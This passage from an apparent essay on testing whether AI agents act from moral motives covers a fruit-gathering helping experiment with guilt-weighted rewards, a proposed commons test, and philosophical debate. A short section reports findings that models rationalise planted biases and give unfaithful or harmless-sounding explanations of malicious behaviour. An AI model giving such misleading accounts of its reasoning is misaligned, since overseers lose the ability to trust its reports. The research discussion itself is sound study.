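The comparison defeats the general complaint, since a built-in motive can still be a motive to help, but it does not show that a guilt term is such a motive. The inequity-aversion formula penalises an agent for being ahead, so the agent can escape the penalty by raising its neighbour's harvest or by lowering its own. Someone who cared about a hungry neighbour would not be content to go hungry too. The formula also applies when an agent is ahead through luck, whereas people typically feel guilt over something they have done. A penalty based on the neighbour's unmet needs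 would come closer to concern. Researchers could test for concern by letting agents either discard food or hand it over, since an agent that discards food it could have handed over is responding to the gap rather than to the neighbour's needs.

### A tall agent, a short agent and a desert

Mao and colleagues tried to infer motives from behaviour alone by increasing the sacrifice a good act required. If a volunteer leaves as soon as their date does, the date was probably their reason for being there. Animal researchers measure motivation in a similar way, for example by requiring 2 responses for a reward, then 4, 8, 16 and so on, until the animal gives up at its "break point".

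A volunteer who stays as costs rise may care about the charity or may just be slow to change any routine. Mao and colleagues therefore count one individual as acting more morally than another only if its morally relevant behaviour is less sensitive to rising costs and its morally neutral behaviour still adapts to costs sensibly.

They based their game on experiments in which toddlers put aside a toy to fetch something for an adult. Two agents gather fruit in a world built with Melting Pot:

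| | Tall agent | Short agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can reach | Trees and shrubs | Shrubs only |
| Can digest | Red and yellow fruit | Yellow fruit only |
| Cannot tell apart | Red and yellow fruit | Trees and shrubs |

The short agent is also clumsy, and only 30 per cent of its attempts to pick fruit from a shrub succeed. The tall agent can feed itself without help, so it does not need the short agent's goodwill. To help, it must take the short agent's welfare into account and learn which fruit the short agent can eat, which it can discover only from the short agent's behaviour. The researchers counted a helping event when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picked and dropped it, and the short agent picked it up and ate it.

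A desert separates the red fruit from the yellow so that helping means giving up food. Nothing grows there, so an agent can't eat while crossing. The agents trained with desert widths of 0 and every odd number from 1 to 15. The tests used even widths from 0 to 20, of which only 0 had appeared in training, and the three largest were wider than any in training. The agents' networks didn't change during the tests, but each agent had a memory that let it adapt to the desert it was in.

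The tall agent received its own fruit reward minus *β* times its lead over the short agent, calculated from running scores that fade by 2.5 per cent a step. This penalty is the guilt half of the inequity-aversion formula. The researchers trained three tall agents, A, B and C, with *β* at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The short agents had no such penalty.

As the desert widened, agent A consistently helped more than agent B, and agent C stopped helping altogether. Helping was less sensitive to cost in agents with a stronger guilt weight. Mao and colleagues decline to conclude that A behaved more morally than B, or B more morally than C, because they had not tested a morally neutral behaviour. Agent A might just have been inflexible. They think it unlikely that the agents would have understood that the short agent was absent and acted differently.

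The experiment is best read as a calibration, because the researchers already knew how strong each agent's guilt term was. The test put the agents in the expected order, which a measure of motive should do before anyone uses it on agents whose motives are unknown. However, there was only one tall agent for each guilt weight, so chance differences in training could have contributed to the ranking.

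The strength of the guilt term also complicates the result. As in Harvest, scores fade slowly, which makes the total penalty much larger than its weight, *β*. If the tall agent stays ahead, each fruit it eats gives it a reward of 1 but eventually adds a guilt penalty of 40*β*, which is 10 for agent C and 30 for agent A (ignoring any discounting of later rewards). Even agent C therefore had good reason not to get far ahead, and it could avoid this by eating less. A count of helping events would not detect this, because an agent that eats plenty alone and one that goes without both score zero.

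The width of the desert is also an imperfect measure of what the tall agent gives up by helping. The tall agent can live on yellow fruit, so it could cross once, settle near the short agent and help without crossing again. Comparing how much fruit the tall agent eats with and without a short agent present would measure the loss more directly.

### A matching test for the commons

This was a helping game with no shared resource to deplete. The tall agent helped one visible individual, whereas restraint in a commons brings later benefits to many, possibly including the agent itself. A version for Harvest would need to hold the benefit to others fixed, vary how much reward the agent gives up through restraint, and ensure that the agent gets none of the later benefit.

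Suppose an agent comes to a patch with one apple left. If it leaves the apple, eight more will grow, each worth 1. If it eats the apple, nothing grows. The reward for the last apple varies from 1 to 16, and a visible gate determines who harvests the regrowth. In one condition, the agent's episode ends right after its choice and four strangers harvest the patch. In another, the agent comes back and harvests it alone. In the third, the gate closes and nobody harvests it. There are no beams, and no other agent can see who made the choice, so the agent has no reason to leave the apple out of fear of punishment.

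| Kind of agent | Strangers harvest | Agent harvests | Nobody harvests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and far-sighted | Eats the apple at any price | Leaves it at prices below 8 | Eats it at any price |
| Values a stranger's apple at half its own | Leaves it at prices below 4 | Leaves it at prices below 8 | Eats it at any price |
| Leaves last apples from habit | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

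Having the agent harvest alone provides the morally neutral behaviour that Mao and colleagues lacked. It shows whether the agent can weigh a sacrifice against a later gain when only its own harvest is at stake. The closed gate shows whether the agent's restraint depends on anyone benefiting. With strangers, the break point also gives a rough estimate of how much the agent values them. If it stops leaving the apple when the sacrifice reaches 4 and eight apples are at stake, it values a stranger's apple at about half its own.

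Cost insensitivity has a weakness as a measure, as that calculation shows. An agent that gives up 16 so that strangers can have 8 scores higher on this measure than one that will give up no more than 8, but it leaves the group 8 worse off. A utilitarian would call the second agent's choice better. Cost insensitivity is evidence of commitment, but whether the commitment is good depends on what the act achieves.

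The test would also misclassify an agent as acting from habit if it never strips a patch because it accepts a rule against doing so. Varying the benefit would help in some cases, since a rule such as "leave what others will need" stops applying when the gate closes.

Learning agents would have to train with the gate in all three positions, or they might not learn what it means. The researchers would also have to keep some prices out of training and save them for the test. If the researchers wrote the agents' rewards themselves, the results would largely reflect those rewards. The test would be more informative with language models, because nobody specified their motives so directly, provided that the researchers also varied the story.

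### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

It is easy to overstate how well the tendency holds when circumstances change, since experiments repeatedly show behaviour shifting with new partners or new wording. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' responses to moral judgement tasks were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

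People are inconsistent too, and a considerate person ought to behave differently in different situations. A fisher who takes more after learning that a hatchery will refill the lake has not become greedier. So the premise should require behaviour to change with facts that matter morally and stay the same when only irrelevant facts change.

Haas and colleagues made this idea central to a 2026 paper in *Nature* on testing language models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news outlet of one co-author's university, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary both the relevant and the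 irrelevant details.

One obstacle is the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on cases they are unlikely to have met, including a puzzle about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. The equivalent in commons games is the models that kept contributing to prevent a disaster whose probability was zero. Their contributions looked generous but didn't depend on whether anyone needed protecting.

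Morality also varies between cultures, and Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can resolve this. One fishing community may consider an equal split of the catch fair, while another gives more to whoever owns the boat. A model that departs from equal shares might be following a different standard of fairness.

Opinions differ on how morally competent current models are. Joshua May, the co-author whom UAB Reporter interviewed, does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and suggests that readers test this by asking a leading model about a moral problem. However, May would count a good answer as evidence of performance rather than competence.

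In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) also distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them. They say that language models understand moral reasons far better than they act on them, and that a model's understanding does not predict its conduct. Of the 69 papers they surveyed on evaluating models' ethics, 66 used fixed test cases and only two let the model act in an interactive scenario. In nearly all 69, the researchers had already picked out the morally relevant facts.

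Commons games can supply some of the missing evidence about conduct, because an agent has to act repeatedly and face the consequences. In grid worlds, the agent must also notice on its own that a patch is nearly bare, whereas GovSim gives the model much more of this information in its prompt.

### What stated reasons add

Unlike Harvest agents, language-model agents can explain their choices, but these explanations don't settle the question of motive. If a fishing agent takes only ten tons and writes that the other families need to eat, that sentence is another output of the same model. A model trained on many accounts of considerate people can produce it whatever the reason for the catch.

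Research on models' written reasoning gives specific reasons for caution. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reviews findings that models can rationalise a bias planted by experimenters without mentioning the bias, and that more capable models can give less faithful accounts of how they reached an answer. Models trained on narrow malicious behaviour have also written harmless-sounding explanations for it. Of the 69 papers Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, 33 asked for justifications and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none tested whether the justifications were the real basis for the verdicts.

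A model's stated reason is better evidence of its motive when it predicts how the model will act in a changed situation. If a model playing a fisher limits its catch to ten tons for the sake of the other families, it should take more once those families have left and nobody else depends on the fish, provided that enough remains for its own future. If it still takes ten tons, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Researchers can also edit the reasoning before the model chooses, replacing concern for the neighbours with an equally long passage about the weather. If the catch stays the same, the original passage probably had little influence on it.

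A fisher that talks about fairness in front of the others may be trying to get them to take less, so its private notes are better evidence of its motives. Even those may not be candid, because the model could still be playing the part of a considerate fisherman, or of a greedy one if it admits to greed.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes testing a model's reasoning with the standard critical questions for each common type of argument. A model that only imitates moral reasoning should fail when a question challenges a particular step. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) instead looks for structural conditions that competent moral reasoning must meet, without using human answers as the baseline. Both approaches could expose a shallow imitation. A model that passed would have shown that it can defend the reasons it gives, but it might still have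 chosen its catch for different reasons.

*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to take moral language at face value. The benchmark scores the process of moral reasoning, and the models favoured particular frameworks, including utilitarian and Kantian ones, which the researchers suggest may be a side effect of common training methods. An agent that speaks of duty in a fishing game may have picked up the vocabulary in training without being any more motivated by duty when it decides how much to catch.

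An agent's stated reasons are better evidence of what it knew than of what it wanted. A fisher that writes "we must leave 50 tons" before taking 30 for itself knew about the limit, so ignorance does not excuse its catch. People's explanations have similar limits. Mao and colleagues observe that a volunteer asked about motives may lie or may not know the answer.

### Is such a tendency part of morality?

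Some philosophers would deny that an agent behaves morally even if it passed every test so far by giving up apples for strangers, stopping when nobody would benefit, and ignoring irrelevant changes. Their arguments come from an older debate about evolutionary game theory, in which simulated populations learn to share or cooperate by copying successful strategies. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, sets out the objections and tries to answer them.

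Justin D'Arms distinguishes altruism, a pattern of acting for others at a cost to oneself, from morality, which also involves such things as guilt and punishment. Bees behave altruistically, but presumably not morally. D'Arms adds that guilt would be unnecessary if recognising lost returns were enough to make people share fairly, yet guilt seems to play a large part in real moral life. Philip Kitcher similarly asks for an account of the "superstructure" of normative concepts around the behaviour. J. McKenzie Alexander doubts that game-theoretic models can capture morality at all. People who punish a cheat also want the cheat to suffer and feel strongly that punishment must happen, and a strategy in a payoff table contains neither the desire nor the feeling.

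Volkov replies that the critics have shown only that modellers must say what they mean by morality. He chooses emotionism, which ties morality to emotions, and defines emotions by what they do, so that a computer model can include them. On this account, an artificial agent could have something that counts as guilt if an internal state played the right role, for example by arising when the agent harms someone, pushing it to make amends, and fading once it has done so. The guilt term in Mao and colleagues' game falls short of this, because getting ahead sets it off whether or not the agent has wronged anyone. The pointless taboo experiment falls short in a different way, because its agents punished breaches of a rule that protected nobody.

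The premise is only that the tendency is *part* of moral behaviour, which D'Arms could accept for people. In a person, regard for others comes with guilt, resentment and the ability to recognise an obligation. The same tendency in an agent without any of these may be closer to what bees have. How much the missing parts matter depends on one's theory of morality, and no result in Harvest can show which theory is right.

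Behaviourists regard the demand for more than good behaviour as a double standard. We never observe other people's motives directly, and we call people kind because of what they do across many situations. The Moral Turing Test applies the same standard to machines. According to Snoswell and colleagues, seven of the 69 papers used some version of it, and in several of these, judges rated the models' moral reasoning at least as highly as people's. John Danaher's ethical behaviourism likewise treats behaviour as decisive in whether we owe robots moral consideration. For someone who has to share a fishery with an artificial agent, reliable restraint may matter much more than the motive behind it.

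Sceptics answer that this reliability is in doubt. Mao and colleagues cite Jilles Smids, a critic of Danaher's view, among those who question whether AI could ever have moral cognition. Even a narrower doubt is a problem, because two agents can behave alike in every test and still differ in an untested situation if one responds to other people's needs and the other to cues that happened to accompany them. Tennant and colleagues' kind and utilitarian agents, for example, would behave differently from each other as soon as the buttons changed places.

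A behaviourist can reply that swapping the buttons is another behavioural test, and that with enough such tests the two positions would rarely differ in practice. But nobody can run every test, and how far we can generalise from a limited number depends on what else we know about the agent. With another person, we can draw on a shared biology and a broadly similar upbringing. A language model learned to talk like us in a very different way, so when it shows the same ten tons of restraint, we can infer less about why it held back.
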